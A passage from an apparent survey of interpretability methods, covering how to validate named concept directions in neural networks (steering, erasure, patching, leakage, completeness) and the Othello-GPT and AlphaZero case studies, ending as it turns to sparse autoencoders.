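Tanyel and Ayvaz ran such a test for grammatical number. An existing benchmark pairs sentences about, for example, "senators" and a "minister", which differ in both number and noun. Tanyel and Ayvaz built new pairs that changed only the number and others that changed only the noun. Changing only the noun had an average effect of 0.00 on the model's output, on a scale where 1 is the effect of switching the whole input, so the noun didn't explain the earlier results. They add that the new pairs can't separate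 the concept of plurality from the plural form of the word.

Autoencoders compress an image into a short list of numbers, called a code, and rebuild the image from it. A number in the code can correlate with an attribute of the image without affecting that attribute when the network generates a new image. *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays* (Leeb, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) tests for this by taking images that differ in only one attribute, swapping one number at a time between their codes, generating images from the altered codes and encoding those images again. If a number represents only shape, swapping it between images that differ only in colour should have no detectable effect.

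### Steering and its side effects

The tests so far only read activations. To test whether the model uses an axis, one has to change the activations along it and predict the effect. Pushing them towards "honest" should make answers more honest, and more so than an equally long push in a random direction. A large enough push in any direction disrupts the model, which can look like a specific effect. For example, a refusal rate may fall because the model has stopped making sense.

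Even pushes of equal length can differ in how much they disturb a model. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, therefore compared directions at an equal side effect. They measured this as

$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_T(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where $N$ is a set of 200 neutral sentences, and $p_0$ and $p_T$ are the model's probabilities for the next token without and with the push. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different the two sets of probabilities are. They adjusted the strength of each push until every direction had the same $K$.

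One of their axes was for "unknown". They asked three language models 4,000 factual questions and took six answers to each. To get the axis, they took the mean activation on questions with no correct answers and subtracted the mean on questions with at least one. They then steered the models towards "unknown" and measured the share of wrong answers that turned into "I don't know". Among errors that a model had not made consistently, this share rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three models. Steering along a random direction with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points.

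The axis clearly controls abstention, but the random baseline showed that another effect of steering was not specific to the axis. For only 33 to 71 questions per model, the main answer was wrong but at least one of the other five was correct. Steering along the axis corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of these main answers in the three models, and steering in a random direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. Sadeghi and Becker conclude that steering switched the models between nearly tied answers and did not help them retrieve facts.

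The name "unknown" is also doubtful. The models abstained on most questions, so abstentions made up 68% to 92% of the "unknown" examples. As Sadeghi and Becker point out, the axis mainly separates questions the model will decline from questions it will answer correctly. "About to abstain" would describe the axis at least as well, and we would expect the same result from steering towards an axis with that name.

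The measure of success has to be independent of the axis. Adding $v$ to an activation raises the reading along $v$ by arithmetic, so the higher reading isn't evidence that the name is right. *RAPTOR* (2026) chooses the change to the activation so that the probe's probability for the concept reaches about 0.9999. The method nearly always reached this target, but a separate language model still judged the text, because reaching the target doesn't guarantee good output.

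Measuring side effects on neutral sentences may also miss damage to the steered answers. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) steered four language models on 210 open-ended prompts and scored whether the intended topic appeared and whether the text remained coherent. Success varied between concepts and models, and steering often made the text less coherent. Asking for the topic in the prompt worked better. This result weakens the case for steering as a way to control models more than the case for using it as a test, because a prompt can't show which direction in the network carries the concept.

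### Erasure

Steering shows that a direction can change behaviour. Erasure tests whether the model needs it. The simplest version removes the activation's component along the axis:

$$x' = x - (\hat v^{\top}x)\,\hat v$$

If the name is right and the model relies on the axis, removing the axis should worsen behaviour that depends on the concept without worsening other behaviour. Removing a random direction provides a baseline for comparison. Removing the axis by setting its reading to zero can disturb the model a lot if ordinary inputs never have a reading near zero, so it is often better to set the reading to its average over many inputs.

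A failed erasure test is hard to interpret. Suppose a layer stores smiling twice, so that a smiling face has the activation (1, 1) and other faces have (0, 0). Erasing (1, 0) leaves smiling intact in the second coordinate, and later layers may use that copy. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) adds that some networks have backup components, which are normally inactive and take over when an intervention changes the usual representation. Stronger erasure methods remove several directions, or everything that a linear classifier could use to detect the concept. They may also remove more than the named concept, which would make a change in behaviour weaker evidence for the name.

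Researchers can also erase the concept from the input. For example, Astolfi and colleagues used an image model to remove the grass from photographs of golf balls. They then measured how much the classifier's confidence and the "grass" axis's importance for the category fell. Editing the input avoids unnatural activations, but it may change more than the grass.

### Why the best detector is not the best control

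The features that best predict a model's behaviour are often not the ones that best steer it, a finding that Bhalla and colleagues call the "predict/control discrepancy", using a term from earlier work by Wattenberg and Viégas. This is partly because a good detector corrects for overlapping features, which makes it a poor direction for steering.

Sadeghi and Becker measured the discrepancy along a whole family of directions:

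$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is again the covariance within the two groups, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ gives a detector that corrects for overlapping features, and a very large one gives the plain difference of means. The tests covered 13 values of $\lambda$ and the difference of means itself, for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models.

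Detection worked best when $\lambda$ was near the average variance per dimension. The AUROC there was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering worked best when $\lambda$ was 10 to 316 times larger. For truthfulness, the best detector moved the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as far as the difference of means did when their side effects were equal. For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the difference of means, but directions closer to the difference of means steered better still. The pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

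A concept may also be readable at a layer where adding a steering vector has little effect on the output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scores how closely a concept's representation at each layer aligns with the model's output. For continents, the highest score was 0.70, and steering changed the output probability by 0.77 in one model. For concepts related to odd and even numbers, the score stayed below 0.05, and steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01. Some concepts were present in the middle layers, where researchers usually steer, but steering worked only in late layers.

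The size of the difference between the two groups of examples is a poor predictor of steering success. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports no meaningful relationship across 50 behaviours. How well the individual examples agree seems to matter more. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examines 36 datasets of paired examples with and without a behaviour. The average of the differences within the pairs steered well when those differences all pointed in nearly the same direction, but steered badly and more often had the opposite effect when they pointed in many directions.

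A detector may still be right when a steering test fails, because the auditor may need to steer along a different direction or at a different layer. An axis that steers well may also be too noisy to monitor the concept.

### Interventions through an unused pathway

An intervention can produce exactly the predicted behaviour and still mislead. The evidence comes from activation patching, in which one runs the model on two inputs and copies part of an activation from one run into the other. To patch along an axis, one copies only the reading:

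$$x' = x_{\text{base}} + \hat v\,\hat v^{\top}(x_{\text{source}} - x_{\text{base}})$$

If $\hat v$ represents, say, the language of a text, the model should now behave as if the base text were in the source's language.

Makelov and colleagues show how this can go wrong in a network with three hidden units. The input $x$ produces the activation $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$, so the network just copies its input through the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second unit is always zero, although changing it would change the output. We can patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$, which doesn't involve the third unit. The activation changes from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2\times2+1=5$, the same as for an input of 5. The patch works because it uses the difference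 in the first unit to change the second, which the network never normally uses.

They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, the model should predict "Mary". They looked for a direction that represents the order of the two names. Patching it from a sentence with the opposite order should make the model favour "John". On their measure, 0% means no effect and 100% means that the preference for "Mary" has disappeared on average.

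Makelov and colleagues tested a trained direction in one layer's hidden neurons. It scored 46.7%, although patching the whole layer scored −8%. At least three quarters of the dimensions in those neurons have no effect on the layer's output, and when the researchers removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the score fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream, the running sum of the outputs of all earlier layers, scored 140.7% and still scored 127.5% after the same treatment. The researchers consider the residual stream direction genuine and the hidden-neuron direction an illusion.

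Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They applied the removal test to the third unit of the toy network, which carries the signal. After they removed the part with no effect on the output, the patch gave 1.8 instead of 5, so a correct direction failed the test.

That number depends on whether the shortened vector is rescaled. Wu and colleagues left it at its reduced length. If one scales it back to length one, as the usual definition of patching requires, the patch gives the full 5. But the suspicious direction then passes too, because only one direction in this small network affects the output. Either way, the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network, which supports Wu and colleagues' doubts about it. In the GPT-2 layer, hundreds of dimensions affect the output, so the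 test can be more informative there.

Wu and colleagues also point out that the GPT-2 patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component doesn't have to change the answer by itself, since several components usually contribute to it. More fundamentally, the two groups disagree about what counts as an explanation. Wu and colleagues consider such directions facts about distributed representations that a good method should discover, while Makelov and colleagues want to know which pathway the model uses on ordinary inputs.

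Tanyel and Ayvaz propose testing an axis by comparing a patch along it with a patch of the whole activation at the same place. This test doesn't require deciding which dimensions are really in use. The whole patch transfers everything the network computed there and involves no training. For small changes, they prove that the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction.

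In one example, a change of input moves the activation by $\Delta = (1, 0)$, and the output increases along $w = (1, 1)$. Patching the whole activation has an effect of $w^{\top}\Delta = 1$. Patching only along the direction midway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.207, and patching the perpendicular remainder has an effect of −0.207. The midway patch has a larger effect than the whole patch because it also moves the activation along the second coordinate, which the change of input does not affect. A training method that rewards large effects will therefore select the midway direction over the true one, the direction of $\Delta$.

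In real models, a trained direction often has a larger effect than patching the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions at 18,221 combinations of text position and layer in six small language models, and the effect was significantly larger at 16,489 of them. At one verb in a film review, patching the whole activation had 9% of the effect of switching the entire input, while the trained direction had 86%. Holding the model's attention fixed removed nearly all of the excess at that verb. When they trained directions at the last activation before the output to match the input's real effect instead of maximising it, the typical error was 3%.

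They say their test distinguishes two readings of a successful patch but does not establish which is correct. One is that the intervention works, and the other is that the network normally uses this route. An audit of what a model uses needs evidence for the second. Axes from a difference of means are less prone to this problem because nobody trained them to have a large effect, but the comparison with the whole patch takes little enough compute to run on them too.

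### Concept leakage

The names in a concept bottleneck are part of its design, but a unit can predict its named concept accurately and still pass on other information, which is called leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts such as tumour grade, which a doctor can read from a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the model has no concept for spread, training can encode that information in the value for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then also changes the information about spread.

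Parisini and colleagues distinguish leakage about the task from leakage about other concepts. Let $c_i$ be the true value of concept $i$, $\hat c_i$ the unit's value, $y$ the label that the model has to predict and $I$ mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Leakage is present if

$$I(\hat c_i; y) > I(c_i; y) \qquad\text{or}\qquad I(\hat c_i; c_j) > I(c_i; c_j)$$

for some other concept $j$. They illustrate it with a label that is positive if either of two concepts is present. Suppose the concepts are independent and each is present half the time. The true value of the first then reveals 0.31 bits about the label and nothing about the second concept. Now let the first unit output 0.9 if its concept is present, 0.3 if only the other one is and 0.1 if neither is. With a threshold of 0.5, the unit is 100% accurate. Yet its exact value determines the label, which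 is worth 0.81 bits, and reveals 0.5 bits about the other concept. Accuracy can't detect this.

One way to prevent leakage is to train the two halves of the model separately and pass only a yes or no for each concept between them. This keeps information from being hidden in the exact values, but it usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. Concept representations that can hold more information leave more room for leakage. Parisini and colleagues found both kinds of leakage in designs that represent each concept by a mixture of two vectors, as Ismail and colleagues' face generator does.

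Mutual information is hard to estimate for units with many numbers, and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) found that the stability of its measure depended on the classifier used to estimate it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses a simpler measure, which compares two linear classifiers that predict the label, one from the true concepts and one from the units' values. If the second classifier does better, the units must contain information about the label that the true concepts lack. In one example, a unit named "young" encoded the name of a basketball team, which helped the model to recognise men. A generator has no single label to predict, but one can run the same comparison using an attribute that a unit should not reveal, such as sex for a unit named "smiling", as the label.

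Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that models usually need leakage to be accurate, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. Without leakage, a model can't reliably recognise reptiles if "scales" is missing from its list. Espinosa Zarlenga would accept leakage if correcting the concepts by hand still improves the model's answers, and shows that suitable training can achieve this. That standard is reasonable for someone who wants to use the model, but an auditor wants to know what a unit represents, and "tumour grade" is still the wrong name for a unit that also encodes whether the cancer has spread.

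A low leakage score can mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports task leakage of 0.052 for a standard bottleneck and between 0.098 and 0.108 for two designs with richer units. A fourth design scored 0.002, but it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so its units had little to leak. A leakage score is therefore informative only alongside an intervention that shows whether changing the units changes the output.

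## What can a set of named axes miss?

The tests for named axes check each axis individually, and none of them examines what lies outside the set of axes. Every axis can therefore pass even if the set leaves out the part of the activation that determines the output.

### The residual

Take a layer with three dimensions and two named axes, which point along the first two coordinates. The activation $x$ splits into its projection on those axes, $Px$, and the residual $r$:

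$$x = Px + r, \qquad Px = (x_1, x_2, 0), \qquad r = (0, 0, x_3)$$

If the axes are not at right angles, $P = V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}$ does the same job, where the columns of $V$ are the axes. The projection and the residual are always at right angles, so their squared lengths add up to that of $x$. We can therefore ask what share of the squared length the named axes explain:

| Activation | Squared length of projection | Squared length of residual | Share explained |
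|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 4) | 10 | 16 | 38% |
| (10, 10, 1) | 200 | 1 | 99.5% |

By this measure, the axes describe the second activation almost perfectly. But suppose the output depends only on the third coordinate. Then changing the 4 to −4, or the 1 to −1, reverses the output but leaves both named readings unchanged, so the audit doesn't detect the reversal in either case. A high explained share doesn't prevent this, because later layers need not weight a coordinate by its size and could multiply the third one by 100.

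The two axes may still be accurate on new data, and steering along them may change other outputs as you would expect from their names.

Running the network on activations rebuilt from the named axes alone would show that something is missing, but not what the missing part represents. To add an axis for it, the auditor would have to think of another concept.

### A board described in the wrong words

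The best-known case of a missing concept is the Othello network mentioned earlier. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the network, a small language model called Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was each game as a list of squares, and its task was to predict the next square. The input included neither the rules nor any description of the board. Training reduced the share of its top predictions that were illegal from 93.29% to 0.01%.

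Li and colleagues tested whether the network represented the board by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than the 26.7% error rate on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer had an error rate as low as 1.7% on the trained network, compared with about 26% on the untrained one. The researchers concluded that if the network represented the board, the representation was not a simple linear one.

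Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the network and changed the labels. Their comparison gives these accuracies at the best layer for each probe:

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

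The reason is a matter of signs. Let $c$ be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let $t$ be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Whether the disc belongs to the player about to move is then $m = ct$, with +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Since $t^2 = 1$, the colour is

$$c = mt$$

If the network stores $m$ along a direction, a reading of +1 means a black disc when it is black's turn and a white disc when it is white's turn. A linear probe can only take weighted sums, so it can't multiply $m$ by the turn $t$, and over a whole game the two cases cancel out. A probe with a hidden layer can multiply them, and Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, suspects that the successful non-linear probes did this.

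With only the black-and-white axes, an auditor might have attributed the network's legal moves to memorised statistics. With non-linear probes, the auditor would have found the board but thought its representation too complex for any axis to read. The auditor would have been wrong in both cases without making a technical mistake. An axis for "empty" would have passed its tests, since the word means the same in both vocabularies. A linear probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy after the network's first attention step. But a full set of such axes, though valid, would show nothing about who owns the discs.

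Nanda found the better vocabulary, the player's own discs and the opponent's, by looking at individual neurons in a project that took about 20 hours. Some neurons were active on every other move. One of them, neuron 1393 in layer 5, responded on odd-numbered moves when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when D1 was black and E2 was white. Black normally plays the odd-numbered moves, so in both cases D1 held the opponent's disc and E2 the player's own. Nanda then trained linear probes on only the odd or only the even moves. They were almost perfectly accurate, and transferred reasonably well to the other moves when their output was reversed. Anyone listing concepts from the rulebook would start with black and white, although the better choice is obvious in hindsight because the network predicts moves for both players under the same rules.

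An intervention confirmed that the network uses these directions. In 1,000 positions, Nanda and colleagues tried to change the owner of one disc by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction for its square. They compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.72 to 0.10. The earlier method, which needed a non-linear probe and a step-by-step search for the new activation, left an average of 0.12 errors.

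### What the better words still left out

The new vocabulary was incomplete, even with 99.6% accuracy on every square. Nanda and colleagues found that the network also represents which discs the latest move flipped. They called this concept unexpected, and it isn't needed to describe a board. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for a disc cut the errors in a similar test from 1.69 to 0.49, so the network seems to use it.

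They also checked whether the correct board appears in an earlier layer than the correct moves, as it should if the network works out its moves from the board. From about the middle of the game, the moves sometimes appeared first, and did so more often as the board filled up. The researchers suggest that simpler cues may be enough near the end, when most empty squares are legal moves. Pushing along the board directions still worked in endgames, so the network seems to have more than one way to work out its moves. An auditor with perfect board axes could have seen every test of them succeed and still missed the other method.

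Later work has clarified both the original failure and the success. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, asked how well one could predict the board without working out any flips. A classifier that knew only who had placed each disc reached 80% accuracy. The linear black-and-white probe, at 74% in this comparison, did worse. Garg measures how much of the remaining room a probe recovers:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}} = \frac{0.74 - 0.80}{1 - 0.80} = -0.30$$

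The ceiling is 100% because the moves determine the board. For "mine" and "yours," the floor was 81%, and the linear probe closed 92% of the gap between that floor and the ceiling. So the black-and-white result was no evidence that the network follows the flips, even though 74% is far above the 46% that guessing would give.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tests whether the network keeps a second linear copy of the board. Probes at the end of layer 5 reached 99.4% accuracy. After the directions these probes used were removed from the activations, newly trained probes reached only 33%, the accuracy of random guessing among three labels. This is a useful check on the residual, and the result is about as clear as it could be, but it covers only one concept, in linear form, at one layer.

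A set of axes can also miss how its own concepts are related. With 64 squares and three labels, there are 192 separate directions, and nothing in the list indicates that "mine on D1" and "mine on E2" have anything in common. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, fitted a probe that has one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f_c$ for each label. From the activation it computes a matrix $B$, and its score for label $c$ on square $s$ is

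$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^{\top} B f_c$$

This probe reached 99% accuracy with about 58% as many parameters as the 192 separate directions, and those directions could be recovered from it. Swapping one label vector for another changed the network's moves as expected. It is less clear how much shared structure this proves. With 64 dimensions for the 64 squares, such a probe can reproduce any set of linear probes, so the evidence for shared structure depends on how few dimensions the probe needs. The version in the intervention experiments used 52 dimensions.

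A network can also treat the same board differently depending on the moves that led to it. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, cite a result by Vafa and colleagues on a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. After two openings that led to the same board, that network could predict a move in one case and reject it in the other. Board axes would give the same readings both times, so they would miss whatever caused the difference. Cao and colleagues added axes for legal moves and for three ways of breaking the rules, and these separated the cases well in the network trained on random games. They also tried an alarm that needs no concept labels, based on how far the activation shifts from one move to the next. It ranked an illegal move above a legal one about 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. That is too unreliable to use alone, but it shows that one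 can look for problems without naming them first.

### Chess concepts from outside human play

"Mine" and "yours" are ordinary words that nobody had thought to try, but some of a network's concepts may have no human name. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. AlphaZero is not a generative model, because it learned to choose winning moves rather than to produce more games like those in a collection. The study therefore shows what can happen in a network, but not how often it happens in language or image models.

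AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the line of play it preferred with a line that its search had judged inferior. They then looked for a direction $v$, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that satisfies

$$v^{\top} z_t^{+} \ge v^{\top} z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every step } t$$

where $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations at step $t$ of the preferred and the inferior line. This resembles building a named axis from two groups of examples, except that AlphaZero's own search supplies the groups and no person has to say what distinguishes them.

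Most directions found this way were not useful, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate the concept, then checked whether it chose AlphaZero's moves in new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter tested for novelty by comparing how well activations from human games and from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct the direction. They dropped a direction if the human games did as well or better, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters. "Novel" here means unusual relative to a collection of human games, so a strong player might still know the idea but rarely get to use it.

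Four grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions chosen to illustrate the surviving concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally they attempted new positions:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, which suggests that at least some of the directions represented something that experts weren't already applying and could learn. But the evidence is weak, because one extra position in 16 would account for the fourth grandmaster's gain, and without a comparison group we can't tell how much of the improvement came from practice. The grandmasters also didn't learn every concept. For an audit, the filters may matter more than the grandmasters' scores, because the method discards any direction that no student can learn, even though such a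 direction could still affect AlphaZero's play.

The same problem may also occur in a network closer to a language model. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studies a chess transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. Probes could read human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65% in deeper ones. The paper describes the deeper representations as alien. That word calls for caution because, as with Othello, low accuracy can also mean that the concept is still there in a form the probe wasn't designed to detect.

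### Completeness scores

If a list of concepts can leave out so much, it would help to measure how much. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a score for classifiers. They take the readings on a set of concept axes, discard everything else and train a small network $g$ to rebuild the full activation from those readings. The rest of the classifier then runs on the rebuilt activation. The completeness score is

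$$\eta = \frac{A_{\text{concepts}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{model}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

where $A_{\text{concepts}}$ is the best accuracy that any $g$ can achieve, $A_{\text{model}}$ is the accuracy of the original classifier and $A_{\text{random}}$ is the accuracy of guessing. A score of 1 means that the concept readings are enough to match the original accuracy, and 0 means that they are no better than guessing.

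In one experiment, a classifier sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 90% accuracy, and four concepts scored 0.97 on it. Assuming guessing gives 50%, this score means the classifier was still right about 89% of the time when it had only those four readings for each short stretch of text. An algorithm found these concepts, but the score works equally well for a list that people wrote.

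Completeness does not grow steadily as concepts are added. Yeh and colleagues give the example of $m$ independent yes-or-no concepts, each present half the time, and a model that answers "yes" if an odd number of them are present. With all $m$ concepts the score is 1. With any $m-1$ of them it is 0, because whether the total is odd or even still depends on the missing concept. An auditor who had found nine of ten concepts could predict the model's answer no better than chance. Testing the concepts one at a time would also make each look irrelevant.

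A low score is hard to interpret, because the training may have failed to find a good $g$. A high score is easier to trust, since it comes with a working reconstruction, but it means less than the word "complete" suggests. It measures accuracy, not agreement with the original model. If the model and its reconstruction are each right 90% of the time but make their mistakes on different inputs, they disagree on 20% of inputs and the score is still 1. The score is also an average over a test set, so it reveals little about rare cases.

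Most seriously, named axes can get a high score even when the model uses only the residual. Suppose that in all the test data, the third coordinate is a tenth of the first, as in (10, 10, 1). Then $g$ can learn to fill in the third coordinate from the first, and the two named axes get a perfect score even though the model uses only the third. The score collapses on inputs that break this correlation, such as (10, 10, −1). So a high score shows that the named readings are enough to predict the answer on data like the test data, but it doesn't show that the model uses the named concepts or that the names are right.

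### Is a reduced readout enough for a decision?

Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, ask whether a few features of a language model give a controller enough information to make the best decision about whether the model should help with a request, ask for more information or refuse. They used features from sparse autoencoders, but the calculation is the same for named axes.

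Two of their requests show the problem. One was for help with an acknowledgment, an accessible meeting and a referral, and the other was for fabricated documents. Both fell under the same policy, and both gave the same readings on the two features that the controller could see. Human ratings of the responses, turned into losses from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), were as follows:

| Request | Ask | Refuse | Help |
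|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting and referral | 0.350 | 0.525 | 0.000 |
| Fabricated documents | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.800 |
| Average | 0.425 | 0.3125 | 0.400 |

A controller that could tell the requests apart would help with the meeting and refuse the fabrication, for an average loss of 0.05. A controller that receives only the two features has to treat the requests alike, so the best it can do is refuse both, for an average loss of 0.3125. The difference of 0.2625 is the information gap, which neither a better rule nor longer training can close.

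Li and Shen picked this pair as an illustration, and the average gap was smaller. On 96 requests from policy areas they had not used to choose the features, the gap averaged 0.117 with one sparse autoencoder and 0.108 with another, even when the controller also received the policy text. Using more features narrowed the gap, sometimes to zero.

The method also separates missing information from other faults. In a test on another model, a trained controller had a loss of 0.541, while the lowest possible loss with full information was 0.338. Of the 0.203 difference, 0.156 came from information missing from the features, 0.036 from restricting the controller to simple rules, and 0.011 from imperfect training. Someone who had seen only the total loss might have spent months improving the controller instead of the features.

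Checking requests two at a time can miss a gap. Suppose asking or helping is fine for one request, asking or refusing for another, and refusing or helping for a third. Any two requests share an acceptable response, but no response is acceptable for all three. Li and Shen built such a case deliberately. They also found a natural example, but it did not replicate.

A positive gap proves that the readout is inadequate for the scored requests and the chosen losses. It doesn't prove that the model represents something the auditor has missed, because the readout is compared with everything on record about the request, and some of that information may never have reached the activation. A gap of zero doesn't guarantee that the readout will be adequate for new requests. With enough features, every request in the test gets its own combination of readings, so the controller can look up the right answer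 for each one.

### Does a narrow audit need a complete set?

One reply is that an auditor rarely needs to know everything a model represents. An auditor checking whether a hiring model uses applicants' sex, for example, doesn't need axes for unrelated concepts. Li and Shen's results give this reply some support. Three labels were enough to choose the best response to each of their 96 requests, because the decision had only three options and the labels could safely omit any other differences between requests. Two yes-or-no features can also distinguish three labels, since they have four possible combinations of values, but the two features in the study fell short because they drew the wrong distinctions.

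The reply is right about positive findings. If an axis for sex passes its tests and changing it changes the ranking of applicants, then the model uses sex, whatever else the residual contains. But saying that the model does not use sex is a claim about every form in which the information could occur, including forms that the auditor's axis doesn't capture. Removing the axis and training a new probe, as in the Othello experiment, can rule out another linear copy at that layer, but not a non-linear copy or a proxy such as a hobby that is more common among women.

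It can also be hard to know in advance which concepts are relevant. Even to answer a question as narrow as whether the network represents the disc on D1 as black, an auditor using linear axes would have needed two other concepts: whose disc it is and whose turn it is.

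## How are features found without naming them first?

An algorithm that receives no concept labels has to choose directions by some other criterion, and that criterion determines what it can find. It might look for the directions in which activations vary most, or for a dictionary of directions from which it can rebuild each activation using only a few entries.

| Method | Input | Objective | Output |
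|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | Activations | Capture as much variance as possible | Perpendicular directions, ordered by variance |
| Distinguishable directions | An image generator | Let a second network recognise which direction changed an image | A preset number of directions |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations of one layer | Rebuild each activation from a few dictionary entries | A dictionary, and the strength of each entry on each input |
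| Transcoder | Activations entering a layer | Predict the layer's output from a few dictionary entries | A dictionary that can stand in for the layer |
| Neurons | The network itself | None beyond the network's own training | Each neuron's activation and the vector it adds |
| Activation oracle | An activation and a question | Answer training questions correctly | An answer in words |
| Natural language autoencoder | An activation | Write a text from which a second model can rebuild the activation | A description in words |

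### Variation and visible effects

Principal component analysis (PCA), which Lu and colleagues applied to their 275 roles, was also an early way to find controls for image generators. In *GANSpace* (2020), Härkönen and colleagues studied StyleGAN, which first converts its random input into an intermediate list of 512 numbers, $w$, and then draws the image from that list. They computed this list for a large number of random inputs, ran PCA on the results and moved images along each component $v_k$:

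$$w' = w + \alpha v_k$$

BigGAN has no such intermediate list, so the researchers ran PCA on the activations of an early layer and used regression to find the input change that best matched each component. The first 20 or so components contained the large changes in shape and viewpoint, and later ones mostly changed appearance and detail. They then looked at the edited images and named the components they recognised.

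But the direction of greatest variation isn't always a feature. Suppose a layer stores two unrelated features along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and their strengths vary independently and by the same amount. The first principal component is (0.89, 0.45), halfway between the two, and it accounts for 80% of the variance. The second is at right angles to the first, so neither component matches a feature. PCA also can't return more directions than the layer has dimensions, so it can't separate all the features in superposition.

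Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, chose directions whose effects a second network could tell apart. They took a generator $G$, a random input $z$, one of $K$ candidate directions $a_k$ and a step size $\varepsilon$. The second network, $R$, saw the images before and after the step and had to guess both the direction and the size of the step:

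$$(\hat k, \hat\varepsilon) = R\big(G(z),\; G(z+\varepsilon a_k)\big)$$

They trained the directions and $R$ together to reduce the errors in both guesses. Directions with similar effects are easy to confuse, so training makes them more distinct. One of the directions they found in BigGAN removed the background from a picture, an effect hardly anyone would have thought to list as an attribute. But a network may easily distinguish two effects that mean nothing to a person, and people still have to choose $K$.

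### Sparse autoencoders

Now suppose that the features along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) are each absent from most inputs. When one is present, the other usually isn't, so most of the activations lie along one of two lines. A dictionary that contains the two features can describe a point on either line with one number, whereas describing it with the principal components takes two. So an algorithm that searches for descriptions with few active entries can find the features that PCA mixed together.

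A sparse autoencoder (SAE) applies this preference to a dictionary with more entries than the layer has dimensions. Anthropic (2023) trained SAEs on a small language model because its neurons seemed to respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. The encoder converts the activation $x$ into a list of feature strengths $f$, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

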